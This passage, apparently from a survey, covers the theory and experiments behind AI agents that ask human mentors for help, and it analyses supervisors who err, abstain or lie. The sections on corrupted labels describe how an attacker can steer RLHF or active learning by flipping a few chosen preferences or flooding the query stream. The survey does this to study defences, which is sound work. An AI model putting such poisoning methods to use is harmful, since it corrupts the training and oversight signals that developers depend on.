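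The way out is to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The positive results assume that it belongs to a known class of policies with a finite Littlestone dimension, the measure of learning difficulty from the previous section. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the states are not too concentrated in any one region. (The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the policies in a class can assign two actions in every possible combination.)

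### The proof in three reductions

Plaut and colleagues build their 2025 result from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The example here has a million steps, describes each state by a single number, and ignores constants.

The first reduction takes a learner that sees the mentor's action at every step and turns it into one that asks with probability k/T at each step and trains only on the answers. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension d, the original learner disagrees with the mentor at most d times, and the new one at most dT/k times on average. With k at about 31,600, that is about 32d disagreements, any of which could still be fatal.

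The second reduction limits the harm from each disagreement. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in some stored state within a distance ε of the current one. If so, it goes ahead; otherwise it asks and does what the mentor does. By local generalization, a wrong action that passes this check lowers the survival chance by at most Lε. In the example ε is 0.001, so 32d disagreements together lower it by at most about 0.032Ld, or roughly 3 percentage points when L and d are both 1. Because the check depends on distance rather than confidence, it would make the agent ask about the encryption library from the previous section, provided that the library counts as unfamiliar under the distance measure.

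The third reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. The proof uses what the mentor would earn in the states the agent has reached to split regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and how much worse its actions are in those states. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the bound on catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs that represent the chance of moving into any given set of states. This limits the difference between the agent's and the mentor's paths to about 0.032Ld in probability at any step. Each of the million steps earns at most 1, so worse states add at most about 32,000Ld to regret. Worse actions add only about 32d.

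### The price of dimension

In general, the bound on regret grows as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The bound on the expected number of questions has the same exponent, but the factors in front differ. Ignoring those factors, both bounds for a million steps are about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10. With n = 10, an agent might ask on more than half of all steps and still have a regret bound of more than half the maximum.

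The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls slowly over time. Based on the exponent alone, reaching 1% takes 100 million steps in one dimension, about six hours of traffic for Cursor's Tab, and 10⁴⁴ steps in ten dimensions. Text models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the theorem in this form gives no useful guarantee for them.

Plaut and colleagues trace the exponent to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent for problems with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable, which suggests that the exponent comes mostly from the dimension rather than from irreversibility. An initial set of recorded demonstrations could spare the mentor many of these questions, but the current proof does not use one.

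The 2024 paper's bounds on the number of questions and the added chance of catastrophe have different exponents. In one dimension, for a million steps, these bounds are about 100,000 questions and about 0.01. The 2025 algorithm needs about a third as many questions, but its bound on the chance of catastrophe is about three times as high.

### What other guarantees require of the mentor

Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. If every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies. Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the optimal policy, so the agent can end up performing better than its advisor. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, discards those that become improbable, and periodically samples one and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action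 directly only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking it. Otherwise it lets the advisor act.

For a planning horizon of H steps, Kosoy's worst-case bounds grow as H^(3/4) for regret and H^(1/4) for the number of delegations. When H is a million, these terms are about 32,000 and 32. Both bounds also contain a factor of at least roughly N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about a million, the most the agent can lose. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the list of hypotheses is very short or the horizon is very long. It also requires finitely many states.

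*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) describes a learner that needs no skilled mentor. The learner specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when somebody or something else carries it out. A coding assistant's policy could be run on a disposable copy of the customer's system. In a large class of environments, regret grows as √T and the number of requested steps as log T. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 and 14 for a million steps. But the constants matter. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the bounds depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to T.

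*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not need a finite list of states or hypotheses. It assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models, which can be large enough to include every computable one. The agent considers the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It calls the mentor at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent would, and it always calls when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

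This pessimism protects against disasters that nobody has described to the agent. Suppose a production database has never been deleted. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until a deletion, after which all reward stops forever. Nothing the agent observes before a deletion is evidence against this model, so its probability relative to the true model stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this model, and any plan that deletes the database has a worst case of zero. The agent will choose something else or call the mentor. The argument works for any event simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

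The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the doomsday model's probability as a fraction of w. If c and w are both 0.01, β must be at least 0.999999 to keep this bound at or below 1%. A period of practice with the mentor in control can raise w.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its rate of asking falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward. But the proofs put no bound on how long this takes, and they compare how the agent and mentor would do from the agent's current situation. An agent that had already made an irreversible mistake would still meet this standard, so avoiding such mistakes depends on the safety theorem. The calculation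 is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda obtain finite error bounds by having the agent only imitate its mentor instead of pursuing reward, in an environment that never resets. They describe these bounds as the first finite ones for an agent acting in general environments, but acknowledge that imitation is an easier problem than reinforcement learning. A pure imitator is also not designed to outperform its mentor, so the mentor has to be skilled as well as safe.

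### When the assumptions fail

All the mentor-based results above assume that somebody answers whenever the agent asks. In the one-dimensional example with two actions, the agent asks about unfamiliar states on the order of 2,000 times. If the mentor misses 1% of these requests, the agent makes about 20 decisions without help in states where a wrong action could lower the survival chance to zero. In a familiar state, a wrong action lowers it by at most 0.001L. Missing 1% of the random questions would matter much less, because the agent uses those only for training and would just learn a little more slowly. A coding assistant could perhaps hold a command until an engineer replies, but a car on a motorway cannot wait, and the model does not assume that waiting is safe.

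The familiarity check also needs a reliable measure of similarity. The agent must be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant example, though it does not have to know L or how the states are described. If the measure puts similar states too far apart, the agent asks too often. Putting different states too close together is dangerous, because the agent may then act without asking. "Delete the test database" and "delete the production database" differ by one word, so an agent that compared the wording might treat permission for one as permission for the other. Plaut and colleagues liken their requirement to a perfect detector of situations unlike any seen before, which they call a major open problem.

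Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's action can be fatal no matter how similar the states are, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The 2024 paper proves that an agent cannot do this if it asks only a few questions, even for some policy classes that are easy to learn when errors are harmless.

The third assumption is that the mentor is safe to imitate. The guarantee requires only that the agent do nearly as well as its mentor, even if the mentor is reckless. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster at each step is almost certain to cause one within a million steps, and an agent that does the same has almost no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no reliably safe mentor, it may be better not to build it. In Kosoy's method, an advisor who occasionally takes a fatal action makes that action look safe to the agent.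 In Cohen and Hutter's method, once a mentor has deleted a production database, the agent is no longer protected against doing the same, because the theorem covers only events that have never happened.

Even a careful mentor may be unsafe to copy if they know something the agent cannot observe. An engineer might delete a database because she has already backed it up. If the agent's description of the state omits the backup, the agent learns that deletion is acceptable in a state that looks the same but has no backup. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything relevant, and list this assumption among the limits of their work.

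A demonstration still has one advantage over asking the engineer to approve the assistant's plan, because an engineer who is safe to copy can misjudge what the assistant proposes. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would be very unlikely to carry out such a complicated sequence themselves.

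## Theory: supervisors who err, stay silent or lie

Most guarantees about when a learner should ask a human assume that the human will answer and that any errors will be random. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions. In the mildest model, the supervisor's errors are independent. In others, the errors cluster on hard cases, the supervisor can decline to answer, or the supervisor has a consistent bias. In the harshest, an adversary controls a share of the answers. A learner needs more answers when it can assume less about its supervisor, and if the supervisor is biased or malicious, some error may remain no matter how many answers the learner gets.

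### Repeated questions

Suppose each reviewer misjudges a code change 20% of the time, independently of the change and of the other reviewers. The developer can ask several reviewers and go with the majority's verdict. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. With five reviewers the error rate is 5.8%, and getting it below 1% takes 13 reviewers. If each reviewer were wrong 45% of the time, getting it below 1% would take more than 500.

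Repetition works only because the errors are independent. If all the reviewers learned from the same outdated security guide, a hundred of them would make the same mistakes as one. Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose all reviewers misjudge the same tenth of changes, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each reviewer's 20% error rate. A majority of five is then wrong about 11% of the time, and even a very large panel can't get below 10%.

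Reviewers also tend to make more errors on hard cases. In the risk score example, a change is unsafe if its score exceeds an unknown threshold. In one common model, the reviewer is right 50.5% of the time when the score is 0.01 from the threshold, and more often when it is further away. Finding the threshold to within 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 answers, as with the almost evenly split reviewers earlier.

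### What silence can reveal

A reviewer who declines to answer hard questions can be far more useful than one who guesses. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) compares the two when a learner is searching for the threshold between two labels. At distance Δ from the threshold, with probability 1 − Δ, one reviewer answers by tossing a coin and the other declines. Otherwise, both answer correctly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, finding the threshold to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² questions with the guesser and 1/ε with the reviewer who declines. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 questions against 100.

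This is because small differences in rate are easier to detect when the events are rare. The silent reviewer answers 1% of questions at distance 0.01 and 2% at distance 0.02, so a learner that asks 1,000 questions at each point gets about 10 answers at the first and 20 at the second. The guesser gives about 505 correct answers at the nearer point and 510 at the further one, but chance typically moves such counts by about 16, which can hide the difference.

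Yan and colleagues' algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeatedly queries the reviewer at points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If the reviewer answers significantly more often at the quarter point than in the middle, the threshold must be closer to the middle, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It applies the same test at the other end. It also discards the first quarter if "safe" labels significantly outnumber "unsafe" ones at the quarter point. The round ends as soon as either the response counts or the label counts are conclusive. Fourteen rounds narrow the range from 0 to 1 to less than 0.02. The algorithm works without advance information about how often the reviewer errs or declines to answer.

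The learner's answer is reliable if silence never becomes less likely as cases approach the threshold, and if the labels that do arrive are right at least half the time. Silence reduces the number of questions needed only if the reviewer's answer rate also falls by at least some fixed proportion whenever a case moves a third of the way towards the threshold. If a reviewer declines 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, their silence reveals nothing about where the threshold lies in that range, and the learner has to rely on the noisy labels.

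Yan and colleagues remark that a noisy label might mislead the learner but an abstention never does. That holds under their condition, but a programmer may also stay silent because a change is long or because it is Friday afternoon. If long changes have scores around 0.2, the learner may settle near 0.2 even though the threshold is 0.7. A product can reduce this risk by offering "I can't tell" as an answer and ignoring questions the programmer never opened. The bound on the number of questions also grows rapidly with the number of features. For the roughest boundaries the analysis allows, ten features multiply the bound by about 10¹⁸ at ε = 0.01.

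A reviewer who cannot settle on one label can sometimes still rule some out. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Counter-Examples for Active Learning with Partial labels*, train on shortlists of candidate labels, weighting each candidate by the probability the model currently gives it. They report improvements over ten existing active learning methods on nine datasets. Their method assumes every shortlist contains the correct label.

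### Approval by default

Many products turn silence into an answer. If an update goes out unless somebody objects, a reviewer who never opens it has approved it.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 updates are harmful. A reviewer examines 70% of the updates (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and judges them all correctly, while the rest are approved by default. She rejects about 14 harmful updates and about 6 pass unseen, so about 99.4% of all decisions are correct. A reviewer who examined every update but flipped 0.6% of her verdicts at random would be just as accurate, but would approve only about 0.12 harmful updates, because nearly all her errors would be rejections of harmless ones. At the same accuracy, approval by default lets through about 50 times as many harmful updates.

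Approving updates without looking also distorts what a model learns from reviewers' verdicts. Consider a type of update that is harmful 60% of the time. If reviewers flip 20% of their verdicts at random, they reject it 56% of the time, so the most common verdict is still right. If they instead approve 30% of updates without looking, they reject it only 42% of the time, and a model that learns to predict the most common verdict will approve it. More data only makes the estimate of 42% more precise. The same error occurs for any type of update that is harmful between 50% and about 71% of the time.

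Extra reviewers help, and if their only error is overlooking updates, letting any one of them block an update works better than a majority vote. If three reviewers each independently overlook 30% of updates, a majority vote passes 21.6% of the harmful ones, while a veto by any one reviewer reduces this to 2.7%. The veto blocks no harmless updates in this case, but if each reviewer made random errors on 20% of updates, it would block almost half of the harmless ones. If all three reviewers skip the same updates, such as those that arrive overnight, the second and third catch nothing that the first misses.

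The developer can measure how often reviewers miss harmful updates by planting some known examples. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted updates and reject 14 real ones, this suggests that about 20 real updates were harmful and that six of them are in use, but it doesn't identify those six.

### A cheap reviewer and an expensive one

Bias can also come from inexperience. A junior reviewer may consistently misjudge one kind of code, while a senior engineer judges it well but has little time. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies how far the junior's answers can replace the senior's. The learner trains a second model, a "difference classifier", to predict where the two people will disagree. The learner sends a question to the senior if the classifier predicts disagreement and to the junior otherwise.

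The obvious version of this method fails however much data it gets. Whenever the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the junior's wrong label enters the training data, and if it keeps missing the same kind of case, the errors don't cancel out and the model becomes biased. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the classifier to keep missed disagreements below a strict limit and, within that limit, to send as few questions as possible to the senior. They treat misses more strictly than false alarms because a false alarm wastes only one of the senior's answers.

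Training the difference classifier also takes expensive labels, because both people have to label the same cases. The learner reduces the number needed by comparing their labels only on cases it is still unsure about. If those make up 10% of the stream, both people need to label only about a tenth as many cases.

Zhang and Chaudhuri calculate how many of the senior's labels this saves for linear classifiers. Suppose there are 100 features, the best classifier errs on 5% of cases, the difference classifier flags another 5%, and the target is an error rate within half a percentage point of the best. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their formula gives about 21,000 labels from the senior, compared with 101,000 for a learner that asks only the senior. But the published algorithm's formula for the number of double labels starts with a constant factor of 65,536, so the paper is better evidence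 for the principle than for this particular procedure.

The savings disappear if the junior errs mainly on borderline cases, because those are the cases an active learner queries. The method also treats the senior's answers as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that both people make.

### Crowds with bad labellers

A developer without a trusted senior may rely on many labellers instead. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a large pool in which some labellers are always right and the rest may answer in any way. If 70% are perfect, majority voting works but needs many answers. Getting all of 10,000 labels right with 95% probability takes about 150 answers per case by a standard bound, and larger datasets need more per case. Their algorithm alternates between training and asking for labels, and the average number of answers it needs per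 case does not grow with the dataset. Each labeller answers just one question.

Majority voting can fail when perfect labellers are in the minority, but it can work again if an expert answers a few of the questions. Suppose 40% of the pool is perfect, and the expert answers a question that half the pool got wrong. The perfect labellers all got it right, so they make up 80% of the remaining half, and the developer can go back to majority voting within that group. In general, if a share α of the pool is perfect, 2/α questions to the expert ("golden queries") are enough. If one labeller in ten is perfect, the developer needs at most 20.

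Even when no labeller is perfect, Awasthi and colleagues can separate good labellers from bad ones, provided that at least half are good and the bad ones are at least four times as far from the truth as the good ones. This doesn't guarantee a good model, because the good labellers may all make the same small mistake. The results also assume that labellers are drawn at random from a fixed pool, which an attacker can violate by opening many accounts.

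Adding more sources helps only up to a similar limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider K comparisons, each judged by M sources. Each source's probability of preferring one output may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences add up to at most ω over all K comparisons. The best achievable regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, so adding sources shrinks the first term but not ω.

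For a million comparisons, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 1,000 to 100. But if each source is off by an average of 0.1 percentage points, ω is 1,000, and adding sources does not remove it. Simple pooling, which treats the answers as unbiased, can do much worse. In Shi and colleagues' counterexample, its regret is of order ω√K, up to a maximum of order K, which here is on the order of a million. Their algorithm avoids this by weighting the comparisons to limit the influence of biased ones.

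### One lie at the right moment

An attacker can put false answers where they do the most damage, and active learning makes this easier because each answer has more influence. Suppose the true threshold is 0.7, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner searches by bisection. It first asks about a score of 0.5, and the attacker replies "unsafe". The learner concludes that the threshold is below 0.5 and never asks about a higher score. Even if all the later answers are honest, they only confirm that scores below 0.5 are safe, so the learner settles on 0.5 and wrongly flags the fifth of all code that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A learner with 1,000 randomly chosen labels, one of them false, would place the threshold very close to 0.7.

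*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) analyses this failure in general. RobustCAL, a version of the CAL algorithm for noisy labels, can permanently discard the best classifier if its early labels are false. A learner that receives every label recovers, as long as the share of false labels keeps shrinking.

Chen and colleagues' alternative, CALruption, never discards a classifier for good. It requests labels less often for cases on which only poor-looking classifiers disagree, but it never stops requesting them. In the threshold example, one in five random requests would fall between 0.5 and 0.7, where honest answers contradict the lie. If the total corruption over n cases is C, this robustness requires on the order of C extra labels and leaves an extra error of order C/n. For 1,000 corrupted rounds in a million, that is about 1,000 extra labels and 0.1 percentage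 points of extra error, ignoring constants. Like RobustCAL, CALruption requires too much computation for many kinds of classifier.

The adversary in this theorem has to choose which rounds to corrupt before seeing the cases. If it could choose after seeing them, no algorithm could reduce its error below a certain limit. Suppose two rules differ on 2% of code changes, and the adversary can falsify 1% of all labels. It can falsify half of the labels in that 2%, which makes the data look the same whichever rule is true. Whatever the learner concludes, it will be wrong on at least 1% of cases under one of the two rules, even with unlimited labels. Awasthi and colleagues also note that finding efficient algorithms for malicious label noise is a long-standing open problem, even for very simple classifiers.

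An attacker may also influence which questions the learner asks. Suppose ordinary code changes trigger a question 2% of the time. An attacker submits 1% of all changes and makes each one borderline, so that it almost always triggers a question. The attacker's changes then trigger about a third of all questions. If the product asks whoever submitted each change, the attacker also gives about a third of the answers, compared with 1% under random querying. Importance weights would reduce the attacker's influence on training to about 1%, but about a third of the label budget would still be wasted.

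In preference learning, too, one false preference can rule out the correct policy. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning policies on human preferences, therefore keeps every policy that agrees with at least a chosen share of the preferences, such as 90 out of 100 if the developer expects at most ten to be false. If more than ten are false, the method may still rule out the correct policy.

How much an attacker has to falsify depends on what they can change. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new preferences may need many of them. It also cites attacks by Yang and colleagues that steer the model towards a target policy by flipping a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies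 systems of several interacting agents and guarantees an error of order √ε when a share ε of the data is arbitrarily corrupted. Ignoring constants, this allows an error of 10% at 1% corruption, and guaranteeing an error of 1% requires corruption of no more than 0.01%.

### Supervisors with a stake in the result

Some supervisors misreport their preferences to make the model suit them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic labeller can make an existing RLHF method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, a labeller who disagrees strongly with all the others gets the result they want by pretending to care strongly about a feature that no labeller cares about.

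A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is 10% with ten labellers. They turn the learning method into a voting rule and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a rule that nobody can manipulate either follows one fixed voter or chooses only between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can perform badly, because the fixed voter may want what everyone else dislikes and the two options may both be worthless.

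Their partial remedy is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. If five people give a feature weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the last one claims 100 instead of 3, the mean jumps from 1.8 to 21.2 but the median stays at 2. This method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the model can adjust every feature independently, and even then it is only approximately strategyproof. It also needs a lot of data, because the bound on lost benefit has one term that shrinks as the number of labellers grows and another that grows with it. With ten features, getting the first term down to 0.1 takes about 1,000 labellers, and the second then requires about a billion comparisons from each, ignoring constants and assuming that each labeller's data cover the relevant options well.

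Developers can also pay supervisors to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, some of which reward people for agreeing with each other when nobody can check the answer. Such payments can also reward people for making the same mistake. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) says that earlier payment schemes for fine-tuning language models handle only one worker at a time, while methods that adjust how much weight each of many workers gets mostly assume that the workers report truthfully.

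Ordinary users have no contract with the developer, and most are unpaid. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead checks each user's preferences against differences in quality between models, then filters and weights the preferences accordingly. This should catch careless users, but not those who answer honestly when the better output is obvious and lie when it isn't.

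## Simulated data streams: learning with few labels and little compute

The theorems so far cover worst cases and mostly simple classifiers. To test neural networks on ordinary data, researchers feed a labelled dataset to the learner in order, as though it were arriving live. At each step, the learner predicts the labels for a batch of cases, then trains on the true labels, which stand in for a supervisor's answers.

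Because the learner predicts before it trains, researchers can measure its online accuracy, the share of upcoming cases it gets right. They usually test it on older data too, since online accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues on streams of photographs in which pictures of one category arrive in bursts. On such a stream, a model can do well by repeating recent labels without using the pictures.

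### Equal compute for every method

Most earlier experiments limited how many old examples a method could store but not how long it could train. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) limited training compute instead and left storage unlimited, because storage is cheap. By their estimate, storing one large benchmark costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100.

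In the main test, the network has already been trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and 1.2 million images of them are stored in memory. The stream adds another 1.2 million images of 1,000 new kinds over 20 steps. At each step the network gets 400 updates on 1,500 images each, so it can revisit no more than half of the stored images. Methods that use computation for other things get fewer updates. Those that pick stored examples with a compute-heavy calculation get 200. Distillation, which also trains the network to match an earlier version's outputs, gets 267.

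No elaborate method consistently beat simple replay, which picked its training images at random, with equal numbers from each class. When the new images arrived in shuffled order, simple replay had an average accuracy of 55.9% and one of the best distillation methods had 54.9%. When the new kinds of object arrived group by group, the figures were 64.9% and 64%. The gap was much wider on a second stream, made up of landmark photographs in the order people uploaded them, at 35.7% to 26.4%.

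Much of this gap comes from the computation that distillation requires. On the landmarks, the distillation method finished 11.4 points behind with a budget of 40 updates per step but only 3.9 points behind with 400. A developer with computation to spare might find the choice of method less important. Methods that need little computation could also fail. For example, a network that trained only on the newest images forgot the original 1,000 kinds.

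Prabhu and colleagues also tried retraining only the network's last layer, which uses less compute and so allows three times as many updates. This scored 23.7 points below full training when the network had been pretrained on ordinary data, and 9.5 points below when it had been pretrained on a far larger collection. Small updates to a strong pretrained model may therefore lose less than these older image experiments suggest.

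### A stream that doesn't wait

*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on a stream that keeps delivering data while they train. The stream contains 39 million photographs, and the network has to identify which of 712 places each one was taken in. New batches arrive at a fixed rate that only the methods needing the least computation can match. A method that needs three times as much computation as plain replay can update only once every three batches, and an outdated version of the model makes the predictions in the meantime.

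Plain replay trained on each new batch of 128 images together with 128 random images from a memory of 40,000. It beat all six alternatives:

| Method | What it changes | Computation relative to replay | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER (plain replay) | – | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | Treats new and stored images differently in the training loss | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | Distils from an earlier version of the model | 1.33 | 18.7% |
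| RWalk | Penalises changes to important weights | 2 | 16.1% |
| PoLRS | Trains three copies to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| MIR | Picks which stored images to replay | 2.5 | 11.9% |
| GSS | Picks a diverse set of images to store | 6 | 9.1% |

The more computation a method needs, the lower its accuracy, almost always. To check whether speed was the only reason, Ghunaim and colleagues slowed the stream until each method could train on every batch, and gave replay extra updates so that it used the same amount of computation. Replay still beat GSS by 17 points and MIR by 11. RWalk beat replay only when replay did not get the extra updates, which shows how an unequal computation budget can make a method look better than it is.

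### Labels that arrive late

Both of these studies give the model the correct labels as soon as it has made its predictions, whereas human reviewers may take days. Csaba and colleagues delay each label by 10, 50 or 100 batches while testing the model on current images. On the stream of 39 million photographs, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. About half of that loss occurred with a delay of only 10 batches. On the landmark stream, a 10-batch delay lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and the next 90 batches lowered it by only another 1.5. Cutting the delay from 100 batches to 50 may therefore improve accuracy very little.

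More training on the late labels recovered only part of the loss. Csaba and colleagues also tried techniques that learn from the newest images before their labels arrive, such as training on the model's own guesses. On the two photograph streams, these techniques did worse than training on the late labels alone, because they used up computation. The researchers conclude that none of the 12 techniques they tried beat the simple approach, although their results include gains of up to 2.3 points on a small set of yearbook portraits.

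Their own method worked better. For each new image, the model predicts a label, finds stored images that have that label, and replays the ones that look most like the new image. On the landmarks, this method recovered the whole loss from a 10-batch delay and 87% of the loss from a 100-batch delay. On the larger photograph stream, it recovered 33% of the loss from the 10-batch delay and 16% from the 100-batch delay.

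On the yearbook portraits it recovered almost none of the loss, which reached 34 points at the longest delay. Csaba and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too short and that the model can't anticipate changes in fashion. A coding assistant would have the same trouble with a library released last week, because its memory contains no similar code to replay.

### Replay since 2023

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved replay instead of replacing it. *SuRe* (2025) tests language models and finds that even plain replay, with one old example for every two new ones, consistently beats elastic weight consolidation and another method that restricts changes to the weights. Replaying the examples that most surprised the model raised the average score from 69.1 to 72.1 on one benchmark, but only from 76.9 to 77.2 on the other. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), where the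 learner gets 50 labelled examples per task, choosing what to replay also gives better final accuracy than plain replay.

Replay does not always perform best. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares it with elastic weight consolidation on a standard set of small images. With 500, 2,000 or 6,200 stored images, replay does better on deep networks but worse on a small network trained from scratch. On that small network, combining the two methods with 500 stored images works better than replay alone with 6,200. Replay also needs enough memory. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), an advanced replay method is unstable with eight stored images but outperforms the paper's own method with 80. At that point, stored images make up most of each update, so the procedure is close to ordinary training.

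A system that keeps learning must also divide its replay among a growing number of earlier domains. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a language model on five domains in turn. Each stage has seven replay steps to share among all the earlier domains. Over the whole run, logic, the first domain, gets 16 steps, while safety, the fourth, gets one. Performance falls by about three points between the third stage and the fifth.

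Giving every earlier domain its own seven steps per stage prevents most of this loss and raises the final score of the simplest replay method by 2.3 points, but it takes 70 replay steps instead of 28. Ten domains would need 315, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of domains. Some of the gain may come from training longer. A model that trained on the domains in order without replay, then had 35 recovery steps at the end, finished only 0.8 points behind the paper's best fixed-share method and used fewer steps in total. The 2023 result therefore holds in a weaker form. Replay is hard to beat and researchers can improve it, but they have to check that an improvement is worth the extra computation.

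### Query rules against random choice

In the experiments above, the learner eventually gets every label. Experiments on query rules instead set a label budget, usually a percentage of the arriving cases. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) uses the typical arrangement, selective sampling in which every label counts equally against the budget. The natural baseline is random querying at the rate the budget allows.

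The rule for choosing which cases to label matters much more on some streams than on others. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) compares strategies that ask a person for labels, some of which also train on the model's own predictions. With labels for 1% of cases, accuracy on a stream of sensor data ranged from 2.4% to 7.3% across seven strategies. On a stream of Usenet messages, all seven scored between 50.7% and 51.8%. Even with labels for 50% of cases, the best strategy there reached only 55%.

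*An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) reports experiments in which uncertainty sampling had an advantage on tabular data when the learner could choose from a whole pool of cases. *Data-efficient Online Classification with Siamese Networks and Active Learning* (2020) notes that uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers, and proposes querying cases that resemble many others instead. *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (2023) still selects cases by uncertainty, but requires more uncertainty before requesting a label when labels cost more.

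In a factory-inspection experiment, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) found no significant difference between random and uncertainty-based querying in any of the 15 product categories. Their paper, *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, starts with a detector that has seen ten normal examples of a product. An inspector's corrections add features of wrongly flagged images to the detector's memory, while the network's weights stay fixed. The corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with a full training set.

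One reason is that the review budget was large enough to cover nearly all the errors, so the order hardly mattered. The simulation also used the true labels to find the images the detector had got wrong, and showed the inspector only those. Inspectors in a real factory can review the false alarms, but they don't know which of the products that passed are defective. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a query rule would work when it has to find a few errors among thousands of correct predictions.

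### Which pairs of replies to compare

For language models, a query is often a pair of replies to the same prompt, and a person chooses between them. Generating replies costs much less than having people judge them, so a system can generate many pairs and show people only a few.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026) chooses pairs by how much people's answers should improve the final model, rather than how much they should improve the estimate of people's preferences. For example, an answer about two terrible replies might improve that estimate, but it is of little use if the model would never produce either one. The paper derives bounds that show how to divide a fixed number of labels among the possible pairs.

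*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) is more discouraging. It studies online direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected replies and keeps generating new ones from the current model. The active selection rule looks for cases where the model is uncertain, then filters pairs of replies by their predicted difference in quality. Given the same number of labels, random selection is hard to beat. This may be because a strong model's own replies are already good training material, which leaves a selection rule little to improve.

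Two other papers from 2026 disagree about what an informative pair is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), from March, favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), from February, favours near-ties. Each choice makes sense for a different purpose. In a common model of preferences, a person picks reply A over reply B with probability

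1/(1 + e^(−Δ)),

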